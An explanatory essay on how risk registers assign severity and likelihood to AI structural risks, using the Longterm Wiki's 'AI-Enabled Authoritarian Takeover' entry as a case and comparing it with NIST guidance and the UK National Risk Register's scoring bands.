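# Rating AI-enabled structural risks: how risk registers arrive at "catastrophic" severity and "medium" likelihood

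## What a risk register records and what makes an AI risk structural

A risk register lists possible harms and rates each one, usually for severity (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood. Companies, government departments and project managers keep registers to compare different kinds of harm, such as flood and fraud, and decide which to deal with first. Some registers now cover AI risks, including large political ones such as lasting authoritarian rule or the concentration of power in a few firms or states.

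One such entry is *AI-Enabled Authoritarian Takeover* in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risks. The entry's data record, from December 2025, lists its severity as "catastrophic", its likelihood as "medium" (with no percentage) and its maturity as "growing". The record also gives three dates (2025 at the earliest, 2035 as the median and 2050 at the latest), and lists the type as "Structural" and the lock-in of oppressive systems as a key feature.

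Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale: the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. A reader can infer from "medium" that the rater thinks a takeover is more likely than a risk marked low and less likely than one marked high. The reader can't tell from the word alone whether it means 5% or 40%, or whether it covers the years to 2035 or to 2050.

The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies the word to widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could mean either extinction or a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. A permanent worldwide takeover would meet both definitions, though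 a takeover of one mid-sized country might meet neither. The maturity rating "growing" is even harder to interpret, because it can describe how well people understand a risk, how developed the controls on it are, or how practised an organisation is at handling it.

### The parts of an entry

Official guidance calls for much more than three words. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, includes a risk register template with about a dozen columns. NIST wrote it for cybersecurity, but its core is close to what the US Office of Management and Budget expects of any register: a description of the risk, its impact, its probability, the planned mitigation, an owner and a ranking.

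The risk description should be a scenario that gives a source of uncertainty, the conditions that let it do damage, the things it would affect and the result. NIST's example of a bad description is "I'm worried about floods", which is too vague to analyse. NIST replaces it with a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, damages critical file servers and costs the business revenue. The rest of the row depends on this description, because a likelihood rating needs a specified event to refer to. On its own, the title "AI-Enabled Authoritarian Takeover" is closer to the vague example than to the full scenario.

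Severity, which NIST calls impact, is how bad the harm would be if the scenario happened. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, for British government bodies, separates the likelihood of a risk from its impact "if the risk does occur". A severity rating assumes the scenario happens, so a high rating is not evidence that it is likely. According to NIST, the rating should also include knock-on losses, such as customers who leave in frustration after a telecoms failure takes down a web server.

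Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens within a stated period, called the time horizon. NIST advises using one consistent time frame across a whole register. Otherwise, the likelihoods of different entries can't be compared. For example, a risk with a 1% chance of happening in any given year has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in ten years, and about a 22% chance in twenty-five.

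The remaining columns are about what people do. An owner is the party accountable for keeping the risk within agreed limits. The response is one of four: accept the risk, transfer part of it (by buying insurance, say), mitigate it, or avoid it altogether. Measures that make the harm rarer or milder are controls, and because of them a single risk can have several ratings:

- Inherent risk is the risk with no deliberate action by management.
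- Current risk takes account of the measures already in place.
- Residual risk is what remains after the planned response.
- Target risk is the amount that the organisation is prepared to live with.

NIST's template uses current risk, on the reasoning that an organisation has nearly always done something about a risk already. The Longterm Wiki does not specify what its "medium" likelihood assumes. It could be the chance of a takeover if nobody resists, the chance given existing courts, elections and laws, or the chance given those that people may later create.

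### From two ratings to one priority

A register with forty entries needs an order. Where the ratings are words, the usual device is a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood in which each cell carries a priority or a colour. Here is a small invented one:

| Likelihood | Minor severity | Serious severity | Catastrophic severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium priority | High priority | Very high priority |
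| Medium | Low priority | Medium priority | High priority |
| Low | Low priority | Low priority | Medium priority |

A rater finds the risk's row and column in the grid and reads off the cell. A catastrophic risk of medium likelihood comes out as "high priority", level with a serious risk of high likelihood. Whoever drew the grid chose that tie rather than calculating it. NIST accordingly treats the thresholds as policy, which an organisation may set and publish for its staff. A rating can also trigger action. In one of NIST's examples, leaders order staff to avoid any risk that is rated high on both scales and has costs above $500,000. People can read such a grid in seconds, but it can put risks in the wrong order.

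With numbers in place of words, the two ratings combine by multiplication. Expected loss is probability multiplied by the size of the loss, summed over outcomes. Suppose that a data centre has a 10% chance this year of a small flood costing $2 million, and a 1% chance of a large one costing $30 million. Then:

Expected loss = (0.10 × $2 million) + (0.01 × $30 million) = $0.2 million + $0.3 million = $0.5 million.

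The large flood is a tenth as likely but makes up more than half of the total. For a single outcome, NIST multiplies loss by probability and calls the product exposure. An average doesn't show how likely losses of different sizes are, so NIST also illustrates a curve that gives the chance of exceeding each level of loss. In its example, an imaginary organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

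NIST prefers numbers to words but acknowledges that some contexts do not allow numbers. The takeover entry cannot currently be rated numerically. "Medium" and "catastrophic" cannot be multiplied, and replacing "medium" with a percentage would quantify only the likelihood, because there is no agreed unit for the loss of political freedom over several generations.

### Where the term "structural" comes from

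The idea of structural risk from AI goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when a person uses AI to do harm, for example by making fake videos to disrupt politics. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories describe only the last step in a causal chain. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes people's environment and incentives, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

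Their test is to ask whether changing the behaviour of one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, would greatly reduce the danger. If the causes are structural, the danger would stay roughly the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use nuclear deterrence to illustrate how AI could change a structure, though they do not vouch for how plausible the example is. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could still strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, that confidence would weaken, and even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even though nobody had misused an AI system and none had malfunctioned, and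 the war itself might not involve AI at all.

The influence can also run the other way. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the unit. Strictly, this case fails the counterfactual test, since the engineers would probably have prevented that death by leaving the brake on. But doing so would not have removed the pressure on the next team. The crash was an accident with structural causes, so it makes sense that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a *perspective* to use alongside the other two rather than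 a third category.

Later writers have often treated structural risk as a separate category anyway. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows for a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries would be vague. Google DeepMind's classification includes such a category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote, distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend), mistakes (the system causes harm without realising it) and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented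 them. This definition extends the 2019 test to cases where the single agent is a machine. Shah and colleagues add that the four areas overlap and do not cover every risk.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 uses the related term "systemic" for risks such as those to the labour market, and also covers malicious use and malfunctions, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026*. Chin focuses on the shape of the causal path and notes that people often call a risk structural when it arises mainly through feedback loops and cascades.

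A competing idea of structural risk concerns blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah wrote that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. This idea can give a different result from the counterfactual test. In an arms race, for example, every government may be behaving badly, and reforming any one of them might still change little.

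The blame reading and the counterfactual reading can classify the takeover entry differently. A ruler who uses AI surveillance to crush an opposition is to blame, so on the blame reading the risk looks like misuse. On the counterfactual reading, the classification depends on the scenario. If the danger comes only from one general with a drone army, stopping the general ends it. If cheap surveillance and automated policing make repression easier for any government that wants it, removing one would-be autocrat leaves repression just as easy for the others. The wiki's label "Structural" fits only the second scenario, and a register entry ought to make clear which scenario its likelihood refers to.

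### Why structural risks sit badly in a register

The template is built around an event. Bales describes systemic harm as the work of many agents through diffuse change, with no single acute event, which makes the scenario column hard to fill. The standard definition of an event, which Chin adopts, includes a change in a set of circumstances as well as an occurrence, but someone must still decide how much change counts. If a government buys a surveillance system, postpones an election and packs a court over nine years, two raters who agree on all those facts may still disagree on whether a takeover has occurred, and so give different likelihoods to the same future. Slow onset also makes the time horizon ambiguous. Whether a slide that begins in 2040 and becomes irreversible in 2060 falls within a 2050 limit depends on which of those two dates the rater uses.

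Listing each risk in its own row also makes it hard to record how risks interact. Bales argues that harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth could make one another much worse, so that together they do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. NIST's remedy for simple cases is to add an entry for the combined failure. If a website and a help desk could fail together, for example, the double failure gets a third entry. But ten interacting harms form 45 pairs, and groups of three or more would add further entries.

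Structural risks also have no obvious owner to list in the register. Shah and colleagues leave them out of their safety plan partly because an AI developer is badly placed to deal with them. These risks often call for new norms or institutions, and each may need its own approach. Governments are better placed to act within their own countries, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no overarching legitimate authority can impose a solution between countries. A register can list "governments" as the owner, but that doesn't identify a party that anyone can hold to account.

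To estimate likelihood, NIST recommends studying past events and the experience of similar organisations. That works for servers, but AI has played a large part in very few of the many authoritarian takeovers to date, and older technologies are only a limited guide. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the theory that Europe's railways helped to bring on the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still disagree about this a century later, so counting precedents won't give a firm base rate for a technology's contribution to a future war.

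Both ratings also depend on how institutions respond, so anyone who rates a structural risk is partly forecasting politics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, in which states agreed to protect the ozone layer, as evidence that collective action can restrain a technology's side effects. Most entries can be rated both before and after controls, as a building's fire risk can be rated with and without sprinklers. In the takeover case, the controls are courts, legislatures, elections and a free press, which the takeover would destroy. A rating before controls would describe a country without any of them, which is close to assuming the takeover has already happened, while a rating after controls has to include the chance that they fail.

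## How one AI risk register assigns its ratings

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit that builds tools for forecasting and estimation, launched the Longterm Wiki in 2025. AI agents do much of the work. The institute instructs them to research a topic and write the page, and a language model then grades the page's quality. The wiki also works as a risk register because it has a table of AI risks with a severity and a likelihood for each. Much of the material behind those ratings is public, including the data record for the takeover entry and the grading formula, whereas most companies keep such material private.

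### How a page gets its ratings

The wiki's style guide for risk pages requires a table that rates severity, likelihood, timeline, trend and reversibility. Its sample entry for likelihood is "Medium (15-35%)". Adding the range is a clear improvement on the word alone, because it rules out a reading such as 5%, but the sample lacks a time horizon. It also sets "medium" rather high, since a 15–35% chance would fall in the top two of the five likelihood bands in the UK's national register.

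The takeover article has the required table, plus extra rows for tractability and global coordination. These are the five compulsory rows, with the evidence paraphrased:

| Dimension | Rating | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic | Billions of people affected, possibly for good |
| Likelihood | Medium-High | How many people live under autocracy, and how many countries are moving towards it |
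| Timeline | Near-term to ongoing | AI surveillance already in use in many countries |
| Trend | Worsening | A long decline in internet freedom |
| Reversibility | Low | AI may block revolutions, coups and uprisings |

The likelihood rating lacks the percentage range that the sample has. Its evidence is a count of people living under autocracy, which was common long before AI. That count doesn't show how likely AI is to make autocracy permanent, which is what the article warns about. To judge that from the count, a rater would have to estimate how much longer AI would keep a regime in power.

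That question is still open, according to the wiki. An earlier copy of the article, *Authoritarian Takeover*, lists "key cruxes", the disagreements that would change the conclusion. The first is whether AI fundamentally changes the stability of authoritarian rule. If it doesn't, the article recommends continuing traditional support for democracy. To account for this doubt, a rater could define the scenario as permanent rule, keep the "catastrophic" rating, and lower the likelihood to allow for the chance that AI-backed regimes fall like earlier ones. Alternatively, the rater could define the scenario as any AI-assisted takeover, which is likelier but less severe on average. The table combines the severity of permanent rule with evidence for the likelihood of ordinary autocracy, so neither rating reflects the doubt.

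Permanence also appears twice, once as a reason for the severity rating and again under reversibility. A reader who treats "catastrophic" and "low reversibility" as separate reasons for alarm counts permanence twice.

### What the quality grade measures

After an agent has written a page, the grading model gives it scores from 0 to 10. According to the Longterm Wiki's *Rating System*, the current version has seven of these: focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, objectivity, concreteness and actionability. The standard is meant to be harsh, with most content scoring 3 to 5 and a 7 counting as exceptional. A script then works out a quality score out of 100:

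Quality = (8 × average score) + length bonus + evidence bonus

The length bonus is one point per 600 words, up to 8. The evidence bonus is 0.35 points per citation, up to 7.

The takeover page has four recorded scores: novelty 4.5, rigour 6.8, actionability 5.2 and completeness 7.5. They average 6.0, which gives 48 points. Its 4,026 words add 6.7 points and its 23 external links add the maximum of 7, for a total of 61.7. The Longterm Wiki records a quality of 61, which counts as "Good". The formula uses a weighted average of seven scores, so the page probably got its grade under an earlier version of the system. The same record has a "suggested quality" of 93, which the rating guide doesn't explain.

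Nearly 14 of those 61 points come from length and links. The rest come from the model's scores for how well an agent wrote the page, and none of the seven scores measures whether the likelihood is right. Rigour comes closest, but it measures whether claims have sources and numbers. An objectivity score should penalise a bare "medium", since its higher levels require ranges on nearly all estimates, but the takeover page doesn't have one. The formula also doesn't compare a rating with expert forecasts or with what later happened.

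The grade is limited even as a check on the writing. The takeover article's table of market figures lists AI surveillance at $1.90 billion in 2024 and $1.74 billion in 2025, but gives the change as +21.5%. Those three numbers can't all be right, yet the page's rigour score is just short of "exceptional". The grader reads about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) for a typical page and returns about 200, so the grade reflects a quick look rather than an audit.

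Pages also have an importance score, which rates the page rather than the risk. The takeover page scores 78. The Longterm Wiki defines importance as how much the page matters to people setting priorities in AI risk, and adjusts the score by type of page: pages on core risks gain 5 points, pages on responses to risks gain 10, and pages on people or organisations lose 15. The definition doesn't include severity or likelihood, so a page on one of the worst risks could still score low if it is of little use to people setting priorities.

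### Fifteen mediums out of sixteen

The wiki's risk table of March 2026 has 62 rated entries. Sixteen of them have a severity of "catastrophic" or "critical", and their likelihoods look like this:

| Severity | Below medium | Medium | High | Very high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Critical | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

None of the other 46 entries has a likelihood below medium either. "Medium" is therefore the lowest likelihood used in the table, and a reader who takes it for the middle of the scale will misjudge the takeover entry. The rating also does very little to distinguish that entry from other catastrophic risks, since eleven out of twelve catastrophic risks on the list are rated medium.

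Nothing is rated low, partly because people who compile a list of AI risks leave out those that are both unlikely and minor. But they should include unlikely catastrophes, which are just what such a list is for, and registers of natural and industrial hazards usually have several. It's possible that every catastrophic AI risk on the wiki has a substantial chance of happening. It's also possible that "medium" has become the default for anything grave and uncertain, in which case the label covers risks of very different likelihood. That would be range compression, but the table isn't enough to establish it, because nobody has an independent measure of how likely these risks are.

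It is less surprising that none of the sixteen has a "very high" likelihood rating. Larger harms are rarer than smaller ones in many fields, and the same may hold for AI (a pattern that makes risk matrices less reliable). Most raters also avoid extraordinary claims, such as the claim that a catastrophe is nearly certain.

The agreement between entries is weak evidence for the ratings. Fifteen "Medium" ratings out of sixteen would mean more if sixteen experts had reached them separately, but the same kind of agent wrote all the pages from the same instructions and was shown a sample rated "Medium". If language models tend to pick the middle option when unsure, or to copy an example, all sixteen ratings share that fault.

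One rough test is to take the sample's 15–35% at face value and apply it to all eleven catastrophic risks of medium likelihood, over one shared period. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

- at 15% each: 1 − 0.85¹¹ = 83%
- at 35% each: 1 − 0.65¹¹ = 99%

If the band is right and the risks are independent, catastrophe of some kind is close to certain. The risks are clearly not independent, though. The record for the takeover entry in the Longterm Wiki lists concentration of power, lock-in, surveillance and authoritarian tools as related risks, and one chain of events could bring about several of them. If all eleven always happened together, the chance of at least one would be the same as the chance of any single one, which could be as low as 15%. So the ratings are compatible with anything from a 15% to a 99% chance of catastrophe, depending on how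 much the risks overlap, which the table doesn't record. The risks can't all be mutually exclusive, because even at 15% each, their probabilities would add up to 165%.

### The takeover entry up close

The takeover entry lists likelihood as "medium" in its data record but "Medium-High" in its article, last edited on 29 January 2026. The article's source code inserts an information box from the data record directly above the table, so the two ratings may well appear on the same screen. The half-step difference can matter when someone uses the rating in a grid with no row for "Medium-High". They have to round it, and rounding up moves a catastrophic risk from high to very high priority.

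The article now also gives probabilities for particular scenarios. It puts the fall of a major democracy at 15–30% over ten years and 30–50% over thirty. The "Medium-High" rating seems to have come before these numbers, because the earlier copy, *Authoritarian Takeover*, has the rating but no table of probabilities. Its "Expert Estimates" section has two quotations from think tanks about threats to democracy, but no estimates.

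Of the later numbers, the ten-year range lies inside the style guide's "Medium (15-35%)", while most of the thirty-year range lies above it. Nothing on the wiki supports reading "medium" as the ten-year rating and "Medium-High" as the thirty-year one, although the numbers allow it. The record's time frame, which ends in 2050, matches neither period.

The two ranges also imply that the danger declines after the first ten years. If it stayed the same from decade to decade, a 15% chance over ten years would become 1 − 0.85³ = 39% over thirty, and a 30% chance would become 1 − 0.70³ = 66%. The article's thirty-year range is lower at both ends. Pairing the two low ends and the two high ends gives a chance per decade that falls by nearly half after the first decade, from 15% to about 9%, or from 30% to about 15%. Such a decline could be reasonable, because ten years without the fall of a major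 democracy would be evidence that the danger had been smaller than people feared. But the same article rates the trend as "worsening" and doesn't explain how this fits with a declining chance.

A bigger problem is that the fall of a major democracy is a different event from the one in the title. The article defines the harm as a loss of political freedom "at civilizational scale", possibly for ever. One large country could lose its democracy without a loss on that scale, and could regain it twenty years later. In the article's diagram, three starting points (existing autocracies, democratic backsliding and rapid capture of a state) all lead first to global spread and only then to permanent authoritarianism. The fall of a major democracy belongs early in that chain. If, for illustration, such a fall had a 20% chance and one in ten led to permanent worldwide authoritarianism, this route would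 contribute a 2% chance of the catastrophic outcome. Other routes would add to that, since worldwide authoritarianism could also spread from existing autocracies. The 15–30% therefore can't simply be used as the likelihood of the catastrophe.

The dates are also ambiguous. The record gives 2035 as the median year, which probably means the median if a takeover happens at all. On that reading, the date doesn't conflict with the article's range for the lesser event, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a takeover is. If it instead means an even chance of a takeover by 2035, the likelihood over about ten years is 50%, well above that range. The article's table gives the timeline as "near-term to ongoing", which can't apply to a takeover that is still only a possibility. Judging by the evidence in that row, the timeline refers to surveillance tools that governments already use.

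The March 2026 table lists the takeover's risk type as "Accident", but the entry's own record lists it as "Structural". The article distinguishes this risk from other structural risks by its "deliberate, coordinated suppression of dissent by identifiable actors", which sounds like misuse rather than an accident. "Accident" is most likely a data error, and anyone who filters the table for structural risks will miss one of the gravest entries on the wiki.

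### What "growing" could mean

The takeover entry's third rating is its maturity, "growing", which the wiki appears not to define anywhere. The rating guide explains importance, quality and each of the scores behind them, but not maturity. The term more likely refers to knowledge, controls or procedures, each of which has its own scales, than to the danger itself, which already has a trend row in the article.

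The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a well-known scale for rating the strength of knowledge. The panel judges how much evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high), then uses both judgments to assign one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Its guidance separates confidence from likelihood, so the panel can state with high confidence that something is unlikely.

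By that standard, knowledge of risks from advanced AI is immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of technological change, and notes that most AI risk standards date from when systems did one narrow task. A related idea is the maturity of the technology itself. *Technological Maturity*, an entry in the online AI threat database PromptRiskDB, quotes Steimers (2022), who defines it as how mature and error-free a technology is in a given application. New technologies may carry risks that are unknown or hard to assess, while older ones usually have more varied data.

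For controls, NIST has a five-level scale for reviewing information security: an organisation has a policy, then writes procedures, implements them, tests them, and finally makes them part of routine work. In the takeover entry, a law requiring judges to approve surveillance would be at the first level if no court had yet used it. The earlier copy of the wiki's article has some of the material for such a rating. It rates the effectiveness of chip export controls as "medium", international pressure as "low" and efforts to strengthen democratic institutions as "medium-high". But it also rates global coordination as "weak", so "growing" would be a generous summary of the controls.

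CIPFA, the British professional body for public finance accountants, has a worksheet that rates an organisation's risk procedures on five levels: risk naive, risk aware, risk defined, risk managed and risk enabled. Staff mark where the organisation is now and where it should be in the short and long term. Its questions include whether managers' job descriptions cover responsibility for risk and how good practice spreads through the organisation. An organisation can do very well on this scale while knowing almost nothing about a particular risk. The scale is also the hardest of the three to apply to the takeover entry, since no single organisation manages the risk of a worldwide dictatorship.

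"Growing" most naturally describes knowledge, as in a growing field of research. On that reading, it indicates how far to trust the other two ratings, and it should affect the width of the likelihood range. Many people instead treat sparse evidence as a sign of low likelihood. An anonymous online risk rubric does this explicitly by allowing a "low" rating when "likelihood is low or evidence is sparse". Under that rule, a risk that researchers have studied for years and found to be remote gets the same label as one that nobody has looked into. The low rating can then become a reason not to fund research, which keeps the evidence sparse.

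A small calculation shows what thin evidence ought to do. Suppose one rater knows of 100 comparable situations, of which 25 ended in disaster, and another knows of four, of which one did. Both would put the chance at 25%. But each should also allow for the true rate being different from the one they happened to observe. A standard Bayesian calculation, starting from a prior that adds no cases of its own, gives these 90% ranges:

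- 25 disasters in 100 cases: about 18% to 32%
- 1 disaster in 4 cases: about 2% to 63%

The two ranges have the same central estimate, but the second is more than four times as wide. Most of the extra width is on the upper side, so a rater who writes "low" because there is little evidence ignores the part of the range that matters most.

A lack of evidence is a reason to lower the estimated likelihood of a risk only if people have looked hard in the places where signs of it would show up. Immature controls are usually a reason to raise the likelihood.

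The same arithmetic, run backwards, shows how much evidence the takeover article's estimate would need. The article gives a 15–30% chance that a major democracy will fall within ten years. If that is meant as a 90% range, a rater would need about eighty comparable cases to justify it. There may be eighty historical cases of democracies under strain, but very few involved AI, and the first crux on the article's own list is whether AI changes the odds. A rater who took "growing" seriously would have given a much wider range.

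## How government registers score risks and where they place AI

The UK government publishes a percentage range for each level of likelihood and a fixed period for that range to cover, both of which the takeover entry lacks. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), issued on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The register has 95 entries, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and they range from plant pests to nuclear accidents. AI has no entry of its own, partly because of how the scoring works.

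### From a scenario to a cell

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which starts by describing a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. Both ratings refer to that scenario, so the likelihood is the chance of a pandemic on that scale, not of any new disease. Rating both against the same scenario would have prevented the mismatch between the two ratings in the Longterm Wiki's takeover article.

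The department then scores the impact in seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and the international order. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, gives some of the thresholds. Level 1 ("minor") means one to eight deaths or a cost in the millions of pounds. Level 5 ("catastrophic") means more than 1,000 deaths or a cost in the tens of billions.

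The scale's seven areas do not include political freedom. An authoritarian takeover that killed few people and left the economy running would therefore be scored under areas such as security or the international order, and might fall well short of catastrophic. The scale's top level also has no upper limit, so it groups together events of very different severity. The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks* notes that COVID-19 was associated with more than 200,000 deaths in the UK. On the deaths scale, the pandemic gets the same 5 as an accident that kills 1,001 people. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could also score no higher than 5.

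For accidents and natural hazards, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood over five years. For malicious risks such as terrorism, the period is two years because these threats change faster. Assessors weigh an attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn the result into a percentage.

The percentage then goes into one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%. Each limit is five times the previous one, so a risk at level 3 is roughly five times as likely as one at level 2. The UK government explains that the top band starts as low as 25% because everything in the assessment is relatively unlikely. Both kinds of risk go on the same matrix despite their different periods, which makes malicious risks look less likely by comparison. A steady threat with a 5% chance over two years has about a 12%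 chance over five.

Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the scores, including by pointing out uncertainty and resolving inconsistencies between the impact scores of different risks. Each score also gets a confidence rating, which takes account of the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind the analysis. In the register's individual entries, lines extending from a dot show how far the true position might be from the plotted one. The register therefore records the strength of knowledge behind each rating and shows readers how it affects the rating.

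The summary matrix omits the uncertainty lines and shows each risk only as a number in a cell, which can hide a wide range of possible scores. For the new entry on digital failure, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of anywhere from 1% to above 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, a range that covers nine of the matrix's 25 cells. The government also groups certain threats to protect sensitive information and plots their average score, which can hide one very dangerous attack among milder ones.

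### The catastrophic row

The top row of the 2026 matrix has six entries. Two of them, a pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure, have a likelihood of 5–25%. The other four have a likelihood of 5% or less: a national power outage, a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, an accident at a British nuclear site, and a radiation release from an overseas site.

The Record gives the exact likelihood bands for the five catastrophic risks in the 2023 edition. The pandemic was already at 5–25%, the power outage and the large attack were at 1–5%, and the two nuclear accidents were below 0.2%. The pandemic was therefore rated at least 25 times as likely as either nuclear accident, even though all five risks had the same severity level. By contrast, nearly all of the Longterm Wiki's catastrophic risks share one likelihood label.

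The UK could face catastrophes other than the six in this row. The government picks a representative range of risks instead of trying to list them all, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. According to an older method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its evidence, a steering group considered additions by asking whether a proposed scenario had consequences that no existing entry covered, and whether it was significantly more likely than entries with similar consequences.

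These are sensible questions for someone stocking warehouses and training ambulance crews, but they make a separate entry for AI less likely. If criminals used AI to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would need much the same emergency response as after any other cyber attack.

### Why AI has no cell

The UK government divides risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are discrete events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The register last included chronic risks in 2020. The government now publishes them separately in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which first appeared in July 2025 and covers 26 risks.

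The stated reason for the split is that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". The register's method needs an event that either happens within five years or doesn't, so it doesn't fit a slow shift of power towards whoever controls the best AI systems.

This is a good reason not to put "AI" in a cell of the risk matrix, but a weaker reason to give no probabilities at all. Analysts can break a gradual process into events with dates. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that a British government will use automated surveillance to identify and arrest peaceful protesters before 2031, even though nobody can say how likely "the impact of AI on democracy" is. A dozen such estimates wouldn't cover the whole risk, but they would at least show whether officials think it is growing.

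The *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes the current state of each risk, explores how it might develop, and maps which chronic and acute risks are likely to affect one another, but it does not give scores. Two of its 26 risks bear directly on structural risk from AI: the "use and capability" of AI, and the dominance of global technology companies and the "concentration of risk" that comes with it. The second title refers to risk rather than power, which is a narrower worry than the one in the takeover entry. A country can depend dangerously on three cloud providers even if none of them has political ambitions.

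The analysis treats AI as something that combines with other problems. In one worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attacks become more frequent and severe. Firms try to hire more security staff, but too few people have the skills, so many firms stay exposed. The UK government advises organisations to write scenarios of this kind, follow their consequences from one year ahead to twenty or more, and then decide what to change. An organisation can do all this without estimating any probabilities, but a minister with a fixed budget can't use the exercise to decide whether to spend the next £100 million on AI or on pandemics, which is the kind of decision a register is supposed to help with.

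AI enters the register indirectly. The 2026 guide requires risk owners to give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events and make them worse. It notes that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and allowing less skilled attackers to carry them out. But these effects can easily leave a risk's score unchanged. If AI tripled the chance of an attack from 6% to 18%, the attack would still be at likelihood level 4.

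The 2026 edition also has a new entry close to the subject of authoritarian takeover. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announces it as one of seven new risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers attacks on election infrastructure, a deteriorating online information space, intimidation of candidates or voters, and the leaking of hacked information. All of these threaten a democratic process from outside or below, whereas the takeover entry also covers rulers who use AI to stay in power. A government department is badly placed to score that risk because it would have to name its own ministers, or their successors, as the threat.

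In its response to the 2023 edition of the national register, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that AI was missing from the acute risks even though it could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) said that the government already treats AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register, but he didn't say whether the next edition would include such scenarios. The department's register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss of control. Jarvis gave no ratings from it. Five months later, the government still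 classed AI as a chronic risk in the new edition of the national register.

The United Nations also lists AI alongside other dangers, but it rates them by survey. For its 2026 Global Risk Report, it asked 1,300 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to rate 28 threats on likelihood, severity and the world's readiness for them. dpa-AFX's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk, UN Survey Finds* reports that concern about AI and the concentration of power it enables had grown sharply in two years, and that AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. Over the same two years, large-scale war rose 16 places and pandemics dropped out of the top ten in every region. The UK's likelihood band for a pandemic was 5–25% in both 2023 and 2026. The real danger of a pandemic is unlikely to have fallen so much in two years, so news coverage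 probably had a large influence on the UN's rankings.

### What "medium" means on different scales

The UK's numbers make it possible to check what its words mean, and the words turn out to be a mess. Local emergency planners use the same five bands as the national register, and Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) gives each band a plain label. The national register also matches its bands to the "yardstick" that British intelligence analysts use to turn probabilities into standard phrases. Here are the two side by side:

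| Register level | Chance | Label in Staffordshire | Intelligence yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | Very high | Anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |
| 4 | 5–25% | High | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | Medium | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Low | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Very low | "Remote chance" |

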